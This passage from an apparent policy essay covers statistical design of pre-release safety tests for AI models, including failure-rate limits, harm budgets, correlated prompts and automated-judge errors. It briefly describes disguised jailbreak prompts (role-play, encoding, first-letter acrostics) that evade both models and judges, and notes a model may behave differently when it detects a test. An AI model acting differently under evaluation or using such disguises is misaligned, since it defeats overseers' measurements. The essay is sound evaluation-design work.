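Many of the figures that regulators use come from custom, including the 10% consumer's risk in factory inspection and the 95% in reactor safety. Drug trials also follow custom, usually giving an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one about 80%. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) traces both figures to manufacturing and points out that wrongly refusing a batch of goods is very different from wrongly refusing a medicine that dying patients need.

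A regulator who wants to rely on more than custom has to justify the failure-rate limit and the confidence level separately. The limit depends on how much harm is tolerable, so a regulator who thinks a failure would do grave harm should set a lower one. The confidence level depends on how bad it would be to approve a model that exceeds the limit, compared with refusing one that meets it. A regulator who thinks delay does little harm should therefore require more confidence.

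### A limit fixed in public before testing

Levy and Perl separate the two judgements by splitting approval into two stages. First, a public authority sets the failure-rate limit and the range of inputs it covers. Then testers sample the system and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the limit. The testers don't need access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test.

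Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit. Society accepts some road deaths in exchange for mobility, though it rarely says so, and setting a failure limit for AI would make the same kind of trade explicit. If nobody sets the limit in advance, the developer makes the trade privately when it decides how to train the model and when to release it. The people affected can also contest a published limit. Many uses of AI have no accident record or existing consensus, so they want public deliberation to produce a consensus.

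Levy and Perl don't explain how the authority should choose its number. In their worked example of an automatic emergency brake, they adopt aviation's figure of one failure per billion hours. They also leave out deliberate misuse, a large part of the worry about frontier models, and the question of who pays when an accepted failure hurts someone.

Another problem is that their statistical tool assumes certain scores from the model follow a normal distribution. When researchers swapped random characters in sentences given to language models, the scores often failed a check for normality. The tool's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values in the two cases reported, but its formal guarantee no longer applied. A regulator could keep the first stage and use exact binomial bounds in the second, which don't assume normality.

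### From the number of uses to a harm budget

The simplest way to choose a limit is to work out how many failures it would allow:

expected failures = failure rate × number of uses

A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses. If a hospital group used it a million times, it would fail about ten times. A regulator who would accept only 100 failures in a billion uses needs a limit of 1 in 10 million.

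Failures also differ in severity. Suppose the regulator sets a harm budget B, the most harm it will tolerate in a year from one kind of failure. If N is the number of requests a year that could produce that failure, and h is the average harm each failure does, then

failure-rate limit = B / (N × h)

In the following invented example, the budget is ten serious injuries a year for each kind of failure:

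| Kind of failure | Relevant requests a year | Average injuries per failure | Failure-rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose | 10 million | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 5 million | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Usable help with a weapon | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The regulator ought to be suspicious that the worst failure gets the loosest limit. The last row assumes that one usable answer in 1,000 leads to an attack that injures 1,000 people. A limit of 1 in 100 allows ten usable answers a year, and therefore about one attack a century. The formula treats 1,000 people injured in one attack as no worse than 1,000 separate injuries. If the regulator thinks the attack is 100 times worse than that, the limit becomes 1 in 10,000.

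The limit would also become 1 in 10,000 if there were 100,000 weapons requests a year instead of 1,000. Nobody knows the number of requests before release, and it could rise quickly if attackers found that persistence worked. The regulator should start from a high estimate and review the approval if the actual number exceeds it.

Levy and Perl propose a related budget, in which one overall failure limit covers several conditions, each weighted by how often it occurs. If a car's camera faces glare in 10% of its operating hours and has a scratched lens in 1%, giving each condition an equal share of the budget lets the camera fail ten times as often per hour with a scratched lens as in glare. They don't weight failures by severity, but this omission matters less for a brake than for a general-purpose model. An overall budget would be useful for AI models too, because allowing ten injuries a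 year for each of 50 kinds of failure would allow 500 in total.

### Risk thresholds proposed for frontier AI

Some older industries state their limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites Britain's nuclear regulator, which considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so cost can justify leaving some risk in that range but cannot justify a risk above the upper limit.

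An AI regulator couldn't simply copy them. If a model gave each of a billion users a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, about 1,000 people would die annually. The same risk to each of 10,000 people living near a power station would mean one death a century.

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help with a serious cyberattack, that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds reflect whether harm is possible but often leave out factors that affect how likely it is, such as who wants to carry out an attack. That makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 3% for defining its risk tolerance and recommended that it state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability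 and a severity.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that testers collect a larger sample if the confidence interval for a model's added risk overlaps the threshold. They also recommend building a safety margin into thresholds, especially for models whose weights will be public. For these models, they suggest a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds but deliberately draw no red lines of their own. To turn the halfway threshold into a failure-rate limit, a tester would still need to know how much harm a model at that level would do.

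### What the losses imply about confidence

The confidence level is easier to derive because it depends on the ratio of two losses rather than their absolute size. Kaur assumes that a model is either dangerous or acceptable. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let O₀ be the prior odds of danger, which is the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable, both estimated before the test.

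Release has the lower expected cost if the odds of danger after the test are no more than 1/L. To get those odds, multiply O₀ by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result from a dangerous model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. The result therefore justifies release if the likelihood ratio is no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

If a wrong release costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, and danger is as likely as not, τ is 0.01. Kaur compares a dangerous model that fails at rate p with an acceptable one that fails half as often. For n trials without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

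[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Getting this down to 0.01 takes 915 clean trials if p is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

The result is simpler if the acceptable model never fails. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the consumer's risk of a zero-failure test, so τ is the highest consumer's risk that the losses justify. The customary 95% confidence level is right when L × O₀ is 20. That could mean that a wrong release costs 20 times as much as a delay and danger is as likely as not, or that it costs 80 times as much and one submitted model in five is dangerous. For a limit of 1 in 100, other combinations give these results:

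| Cost ratio L | Chance of danger before the test | Confidence level needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 95% | 299 |
| 100 | 10% | 91% | 240 |
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 459 |
| 100 | 90% | 99.89% | 677 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.99% | 917 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 99.9999% | 1,375 |

If one person puts the cost of a wrong release, L, at 100 and another puts it at 1,000,000, the second would ask for only three times as many trials. This low sensitivity makes the rule more usable, since nobody can estimate L precisely.

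The bottom rows of the table overstate how much testing can show, though. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test can't detect the danger at all, perhaps because the automated judge doesn't recognise it. A dangerous model then has at least a 1% chance of a clean result, however many prompts the testers use. The likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.01, so at even odds no number of clean trials would justify release if L were 10,000. Beyond a certain point, checking the judge is more useful than running more prompts.

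Kaur's rule also measures the strength of a clean result without ensuring that good models will produce one. An acceptable model with a failure rate of 1 in 200 has only about a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without a failure, so a regulator who required a clean run would reject almost all such models. The same rule can allow failures in a larger test. In 5,000 trials, the likelihood ratio stays below 0.01 with up to 29 failures, and the 1-in-200 model would pass about 82% of the time.

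### Drug approvals and the severity of the disease

Drug researchers have done a fuller version of this calculation using Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a loss to each error and a prior probability to each state of the world, then finds the test with the lowest expected loss. Montazerhodjat and Lo applied it to 25 of the deadliest diseases in the US, measuring losses in harm to patients rather than money.

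They based the cost of approving an ineffective drug on the average harm from medical treatment, which they put at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For the cost of refusing an effective drug, they used the severity of the disease on the same scale, calculated from deaths and disability among people who have it. They assumed that a drug was as likely to work as not, and included the harm to patients who take an ineffective drug during the trial or wait for an effective one. These are some of the results:

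| Disease | Severity | Best false-acceptance rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The customary rate is 2.5% for all of these diseases. In the published version of the analysis, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

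People with pancreatic cancer lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work and a great deal by missing one that does. Prostate cancer scores much lower on severity, which Montazerhodjat and Lo attribute to existing treatments. The same reasoning applies to AI models. If people can already use a similar approved model, delaying a new one deprives them only of the improvement, which supports a low false-acceptance rate. A higher rate would be easier to justify for a model that did something valuable that no other model could do.

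Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the customary trial, which has a 2.5% false-acceptance rate and 90% power, to find what kind of disease would make it the best choice. The disease would affect about 17,500 people and have a severity of 0.02. That severity is lower than the average harm they assigned to treatment itself, so it is a strange basis for testing cancer drugs.

The assumption of even odds is optimistic for diseases for which most drug candidates have failed. The calculation also treats the mix of drugs as fixed, although a looser standard could change which drugs companies test.

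### Tests that bad products can afford to gamble on

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, make this criticism of the drug analysis. A company that knows its product is bad can treat an approval test as a lottery ticket. It pays C for the test and has a probability α of winning the profit R that approval brings. The ticket is worth buying if α × R is more than C, so the regulator can deter such companies by setting

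α ≤ C / R

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derives a test of this kind and calculates that α would be around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, much looser than the customary 2.5%. This figure is for an average trial, however, and profits differ widely.

In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings $100 million in profit, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Cutting the false-acceptance rate to 0.5% would make trials of ineffective drugs unprofitable again.

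They also looked at simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming trials that cost $50 million in total. If the agency requires two successful trials, an ineffective drug is worth testing only if approval would bring more than $80 billion in profit. The break-even profit is $10 billion with one trial at a stricter significance level, and only about $1 billion if success in either of two trials is enough.

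AI tests are much cheaper, so the gamble is more attractive. Suppose that running 299 automated prompts costs $1,000 and that releasing the model would bring $1 billion in profit. A developer whose model is exactly at the limit of 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of passing, so it pays $1,000 for an expected profit of $50 million. The cost of training doesn't discourage the developer, because it has already spent that money.

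To deter this developer through the test alone, the regulator would need a false-acceptance rate of about one in a million, which takes 1,375 prompts with no failures. A good model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass that test only 25% of the time. The regulator could instead use a larger test that allows some failures, or make failing more expensive. If failing meant a six-month wait that cost the developer $100 million, gambling on a test with a 5% false-acceptance rate would lose it $45 million on average. Any penalty above about $53 million would be enough to deter it.

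A waiting period also hurts developers whose good models fail by chance, so it should be combined with a plan that good models rarely fail, such as one that allows two failures in 628 prompts.

Submitting several versions of a model raises the chance of a false acceptance, just as retesting one version does. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the right correction for multiple tests depends on research costs. Each test should be stricter if testing many hypotheses costs no more than testing one, but no correction is needed if the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Extra versions of an AI model cost little to test, so stricter tests are appropriate.

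The theory assumes that the company knows whether its product is bad. Bates and colleagues admit that drug companies seldom know this, and that their calculation omits lawsuits and reputational damage, which both discourage gambling. AI developers can often know more than drug companies because they can privately run a similar test before they apply. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) relax the assumption by modelling a company that has only private beliefs about its product, and they check their results against data on drug approvals. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to experiments that change as results come in.

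### Unknown priors, catastrophic losses and who sets the weights

Developers and regulators will rarely agree on a prior. If the prior probability of danger could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the table above gives a range of 240 to 677 clean trials when L is 100. The regulator can publish the range and require the higher figure, which adds little cost if the test is automated. Expert attack campaigns are too expensive to repeat that many times, so the choice of prior matters more for them.

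The incentive rule avoids the problem. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) shows that setting α to the ratio of cost to benefit gives the best worst-case result for a regulator who doesn't want to choose a prior. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) adds that the regulator can learn about a company's private beliefs from its decision to pay for a trial, and recommends a false-acceptance rate strictly below the ratio.

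But the regulator then has to know the profit from approval, and the developer has an incentive to understate it. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the permitted profit depend on the strength of the evidence. The company chooses from a menu of profit caps, all designed so that a bad product can't be expected to earn back the cost of its trial. A staged release of an AI model would work similarly, since it limits the number of paying users until the developer has stronger evidence.

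Catastrophic losses are harder to value. Suppose a regulator values the loss from an attack that kills a million people at $10 trillion and the loss from a three-month delay at $1 billion. L is then 10,000, but that figure depends almost entirely on a guess about an event that has never happened. Developers can argue in the other direction that delay causes deaths by holding up medical discoveries, and the pancreatic cancer result shows how far such an argument can loosen a standard. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty, partly because some harms can't be quantified.

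The best response is to keep catastrophic harm out of the trade-off. The regulator can set the failure-rate limit as a cap that no benefit can override, then use L only to choose the confidence level, where a bad guess at L does limited damage. Catastrophic failures remain just as hard to test for. At a limit of 1 in 1,000,000, an L of 10,000 and even odds, the developer would need about 9.2 million trials without a failure.

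Someone still has to choose the weights. Montazerhodjat and Lo recognise that a dying patient and a drug company's shareholders will see the same risk differently, and argue that an explicit calculation can take everyone's views into account. A patient who takes the risk of a drug usually also stands to benefit from it, but a person injured in an attack planned with an AI model may never have used the model. Developers and their customers should therefore not be the only ones who set the weights.

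The customary 95% confidence level also implies a cost ratio, so a regulator that uses it is still choosing one. If the regulator publishes that ratio, people can object to it.

Raman and colleagues want several groups, including people with expertise outside AI, to set thresholds together. Technical standards bodies would be a poor choice because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, those in Europe usually avoid hard questions of value. Levy and Perl would have such bodies turn limits into technical standards after a public process has settled the numbers. For the most serious harms, an elected legislature could set the harm budget and leave the regulator to update the estimates of use and severity needed to convert it into a limit.

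## Sample sizes for harmful outputs that testing can count

Testing works best on failures common enough to turn up in a few thousand prompts, such as harmful answers to risky requests. For these, a regulator can realistically set a limit of 1 failure in 100 prompts, or 1 in 1,000 with more effort. But the standard formulas assume that prompts are independent and that the judge scoring the answers makes no mistakes. Neither is true of most AI tests, so the test plan has to correct for related prompts and judging errors.

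### What eight existing test suites can show

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with the sample sizes that various claims require. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, one of the eight, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57% at 95% confidence, or about 1 in 174. The same result on the largest suite, which has 2,100 items, lowers the bound to 0.14%, or about 1 in 701. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to support a limit of 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on 2,100 prompts 12% of the time.

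The audit covers only the size of each suite, and some suites don't measure harmful answers at all. The smallest, XSTest, uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The figures therefore show what tests of these sizes could establish if their prompts were suitable and independent.

Kaur also calculates how many clean trials it takes to support various claims. The column headings give the failure rate of a dangerous model. Three rows use the likelihood ratio, again comparing the dangerous model with an acceptable one that fails half as often.

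| What a clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keeps false acceptance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds of danger tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds of danger a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A suite of 2,100 prompts supports every claim in the first column but only the weakest one in the second. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit, which rules out every claim in the last column.

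A single failure matters more when the rate being tested for is lower. At a rate of 1 in 100, a run of 520 prompts with no failures cuts the odds of danger by a factor of about 14, and a run with one failure still cuts them by a factor of about 7. At 1 in 1,000, a run with no failures cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, while a run with one failure multiplies them by about 1.5.

### Defining the failure and the prompts

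A model's measured failure rate can change several-fold depending on what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, collected 100 answers to each of 90 risky prompts from two small open models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B. If only harmful answers count as failures, Gemma fails 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. If answers that avoid the request without clearly refusing it also count, the rates rise to 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting incoherent answers as well leaves Gemma's rate unchanged but raises GPT-OSS's to 7.8%. Gemma's rate is between 2.5 and 11 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

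A test of harm shouldn't count incoherent answers, because they are of no use to an attacker. Evasive answers are harder to classify, so before testing begins the regulator should publish examples of answers that count and answers that don't.

The next step is to define the population of prompts precisely enough for testers to draw from it at random. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a programming language for this. The tester writes a program that picks related scenarios at random and turns them into prompts, which makes the draws independent and allows an exact confidence interval. They used this method to show, at 95% confidence, that the small model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a stated set of adversarial prompts. Anyone can read the program to see which prompts the result covers.

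The mix of prompts in a test matters as much as their range. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four large open Chinese models 538 plain risky prompts in Chinese and 8,877 versions disguised with tricks such as role-play, encoding and hidden text. The models gave unsafe answers to 0.93% to 3.35% of the plain prompts and 11.68% to 30.05% of the disguised ones. A model that failed on 1% of plain prompts and 12% of disguised ones would have an overall failure rate of 2.1% if one prompt in ten were disguised and 6.5% if half were.

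Nobody outside the developers has good data for setting this mix. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks on AI models, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing test suites. Until one exists, the regulator should set a separate limit for disguised requests, so that a developer can't pass by including few of them.

### Prompts that share a template

Testers often write a few templates and generate many variants of each. A model that fails on one variant is more likely to fail on the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new prompt would. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

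design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. ρ is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if all variants of a template always give the same result. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 294 independent prompts.

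Two studies that measured the correlation found it higher than 0.1, though neither tested for harmful answers. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined how far Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear. It used the same 350 prompts across models and settings, and the correlation within prompts was 0.171, so its 8,830 answers were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined which people AI models mention by name. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

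Adding variants of T templates can't raise the effective sample size above T/ρ, so a developer that needs more evidence than that has to write new scenarios. Yang and colleagues' 9,415 prompts came from 269 points in a safety policy, or 35 prompts per point. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 2,140 independent prompts, and even a million variants of the same 269 points would be equivalent to fewer than 2,690.

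The design effect is only a rough guide when failures are rare, because it corrects the variance of an average, while a zero-failure test depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. For a limit of 1 in 100, with 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, a test needs about 1,017 clean prompts according to the design effect, but only 625 under the beta-binomial model. Ordinary error bars can also be wrong when questions are clustered. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

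### Repeated answers and new prompts

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, while asking new questions shows how it handles the range of requests users might send. Zhou, Yao and colleagues compared the two in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026). They sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and in four other versions, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other version.

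They then sent each request in its original wording five times to two of the models at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The repeats produced no new unsafe answers to any of the 370 requests, although 98% of one model's repeated answers differed in wording. A developer that only repeated requests could therefore have judged the model stable and missed the failures that rewording exposed.

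No rewording was consistently more dangerous than the original, and the average rate of unsafe answers changed little. Rewording mainly changed which requests got unsafe answers. Testers can therefore estimate the average rate by drawing one wording of each request at random. To estimate how often an attacker who tries all five wordings would succeed, they should count a request as a failure if any wording gets an unsafe answer.

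Repeating each prompt matters more at higher temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or full help, and the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. With two labels, safe and unsafe, the average was 11% or 18%, depending on whether partial help counted as safe. For one model, a single answer's label matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1.

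Larsen also found changes on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0, where Zhou and colleagues found none. The two studies used different models and labels, and some of Larsen's changes occurred because the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers.

To estimate the average failure rate, testers learn more from new prompts than from repeated answers to the same prompt. If repeated answers have a correlation of 0.5, then 3,000 answers spread over 300 prompts give only about as much information as 545 answers to independent prompts. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and more at high temperatures, so that the majority label is reliable. That label is the wrong target for a failure-rate limit, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer four times in ten has a safe majority label but still harms many users.

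Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't change the expected average score, so it can't explain why Broadwater's two tests gave different results. With three answers per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 for safety, but with 100 answers they failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the first test gave half marks to evasive answers and the second counted them as failures. Under the first test's scoring, the 100-answer results would still be only about 0.88 and 0.92, so something else must have differed between the tests.

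Repeats are useful when the concern is a persistent attacker. Where at least one of Larsen's 20 answers fully complied, an attacker would typically need only about two attempts to get one that did.

### Errors by automated judges

The choice of judge can change a test's result. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used a different judge to rescore the same answers from a Gemini model, and the measured unsafe rate rose from 6.4% to 17.4%. The two judges agreed about 98% of the time on whether the model had refused. Refusal is therefore easier to score consistently, but a standard based on it would penalise a model that steers a user somewhere safe without formally refusing.

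Judges miss some harmful answers and wrongly flag some safe ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), human experts checked 270 answers and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had passed, about 13% of the harmful answers. In *SARSteer* (2025), a test of models that process audio, the judge missed only three of 186 harmful answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. At those error rates, the judge would flag about 14.5% of the answers from a model that fails 1% of the time, and about 13.7% from a model that never fails.

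Asking the same judge again doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Judges' accuracy also varies with the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice. Yang and colleagues tested seven judges on disguised prompts, and none had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms. All seven missed more unsafe answers when the first letters of lines spelled out the harmful text, so a disguise that works on the model may also work on the judge. Testers should measure the judge's errors separately for each type of harm and disguise.

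Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms. A model at the limit of 1 harmful answer in 100 then has only 0.8% of its answers flagged, and it passes the 299-prompt test 9% of the time instead of 5%. To restore the 5% risk, the test needs 373 prompts with no flags. If testers estimated the 20% from only 100 harmful answers, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 28%, which would require 415 prompts.

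### Correcting the test for the judge

False alarms require a different correction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. People first label a small calibration set of answers, which shows how often the judge flags harmful answers (t) and safe ones (f). If the failure-rate limit is p, a model exactly at the limit will have a flagged rate of

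p′ = f + (t − f)p

The judge then scores a much larger set of n answers. To pass at 95% confidence, the model's flagged rate must be below

p′ − 1.645 × √[p′(1 − p′)/n + p²t(1 − t)/h + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/s]

where h and s are the numbers of harmful and safe answers in the calibration set. The first term under the square root covers chance in the large test, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge. A small calibration set therefore makes the test harder to pass.

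Feng and colleagues tried the method on simulated data, two collections of online comments and a set of answers from an older open model, Alpaca-7B. The method kept false acceptance at about 5%. With an accurate judge, it approved good models more often than a test using only the human labels, but with a poor judge it did worse. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's scores to make an estimate based on human labels more precise, usually approved good models even more often. All the practical methods did worse than a version of the test given the judge's exact error rates.

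One of their simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers. At a limit of 1%, false alarms are a much bigger problem. Suppose the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 2% of safe ones, and people have labelled 200 harmful and 1,000 safe answers. With 10,000 judged answers, p′ is 2.78% and the pass mark is about 2.01%. The judge would flag an average of 2% of answers from a model that never fails, so that model would pass only about half the time.

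Feng and colleagues' condition for beating a human-only test shows the same problem. If the limit is 25%, the true failure rate is 20% and the judge catches 90% of failures, the judge can wrongly flag up to about 11% of safe answers and still be worth using. If the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, it can wrongly flag only about 0.2%. The researchers also warn that their normal approximation may lose accuracy when failures are rare.

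Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same two error rates to correct the estimate itself:

estimated failure rate = (flagged rate − f) / (t − f)

With the judge above, a flagged rate of 2.5% implies a true rate of about 0.64%. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty from the calibration set, and they show how to divide the human labelling between harmful and safe answers to make the interval as narrow as possible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable when the calibration set is small.

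For limits near 1 in 100, it is simpler to have people check every answer the judge flags. This removes the judge's false alarms, so only its misses need a statistical correction. In a test of 1,500 mostly safe answers, even the *SARSteer* judge would flag only about 200 for people to read.

### A worked plan for fraud requests

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how often a model gives usable help with fraud. The plan below fixes the main choices before testing:

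| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Failure | An answer that would help someone carry out a fraud, according to published examples |
| Trial unit | One prompt, sent once in a new conversation, at the settings used for release |
| Population | Fraud scenarios and wordings drawn at random from a documented collection |
| Failure-rate limit | 1 in 100 |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Sample | 300 scenarios with five wordings each, or 1,500 prompts |
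| Acceptance number | 5 |

An automated judge reads all 1,500 answers. Two people review each answer it flags, and if they disagree, a third decides. To measure how often the judge misses harmful answers, testers also give it 300 fraud answers from a version of the model without safeguards, all of which people have already labelled harmful. If it misses 15 of them, its miss rate is below 10% at 99% confidence. For a model with a failure rate at the 1% limit, the judge would then catch failures in at least 0.9% of answers on average.

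The sample size also has to allow for similar results within a scenario. With five wordings per scenario, a correlation of 0.2, which is between the two measured values above, gives a design effect of 1.8, so the 1,500 prompts are worth about 833 independent ones. Under the beta-binomial model, an AI model with a caught failure rate of 0.9% has a 3.4% chance of producing five or fewer failures. Adding the 1% risk that the judge's miss rate is above 10% brings the total to 4.4%, within the 5% that the confidence level allows. Treating the prompts as independent would have put the 3.4% chance at less than 1%.

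A good model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes about 97% of the time. Cutting the test to 190 scenarios and allowing two failures would keep the consumer's risk within 5%, but the good model would pass only about 88% of the time. This is because its rare failures tend to come in groups, and a single bad scenario can produce three, more than the two allowed.

The correlation is the weakest assumption. Five or fewer failures in a run are too few to estimate it, so the developer needs evidence from an earlier test in which failures were more common. If the correlation is really 0.3, the 3.4% rises to 5.1%, and the plan no longer meets the standard. The developer would then have to add scenarios or use fewer wordings of each.

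If the model produces five or fewer failures, the developer can state, "At 95% confidence, the model gives usable help with fraud in response to fewer than 1 in 100 prompts from the stated collection, when each prompt is sent once at the release settings." The published result should include the number of failures, the judge's measured errors and the assumed correlation. With no failures, the developer could claim an upper bound of about 0.34%. The rule of three would give 0.2%, but it assumes independent prompts and a perfect judge.

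The developer can't shorten the statement to "the model refuses 99% of fraud requests", because real requests may differ from the collection and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. The statement also doesn't cover a fraudster who keeps trying. If the regulator wants to limit that risk to 1 in 100 as well, a zero-failure test would need at least 299 independent scenarios. Testers would attack each scenario as many times as a determined fraudster would try, and count it as a failure if any attempt succeeded.

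## Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The fraud plan limits how often a model gives harmful help. For the most serious harms, such as biological weapons, regulators usually want to know whether a skilled and persistent user could get dangerous help from the model at all. A model with a low failure rate may still be able to give that help. If 10,000 people ask a model for help with a weapon and only one, an expert, gets anything useful, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but the model has the capability.

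A success is also much stronger evidence than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it can do at least that much. A failure may only mean that they prompted the model badly. In Kaur's analysis, if testers reproduce a success using a procedure that gives false successes 5% of the time, the odds that the model is capable rise 20-fold. But if a capable model succeeds only once in 10,000 prompts, 1,000 prompts without a success lower those odds by less than 10%.

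A success counts for this much only if the test scored it correctly. Anthropic says one of its automated biology tests may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would, and the company plans to drop the test. Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker might still be able to use. Anthropic mostly used such a version when it had people test Claude Mythos 5.1 for biological and chemical risks in 2026.

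### Testing a success rate against a threshold

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a claim about its success rate. Their test assumes that this rate is at or above a safety threshold, and testers can reject that assumption only if they see few enough successes. The calculation is the same as in acceptance sampling, with successes in place of defective items.

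To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 10%, the developer needs 29 trials with no successes, or 89 with no more than four. A model with a true success rate of 2% passes the 29-trial test 56% of the time and the 89-trial test 97% of the time.

If a model's success rate is right at the 10% threshold, a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Allowing four successes makes sense only if an occasional success is tolerable, for example on an early step of a long task.

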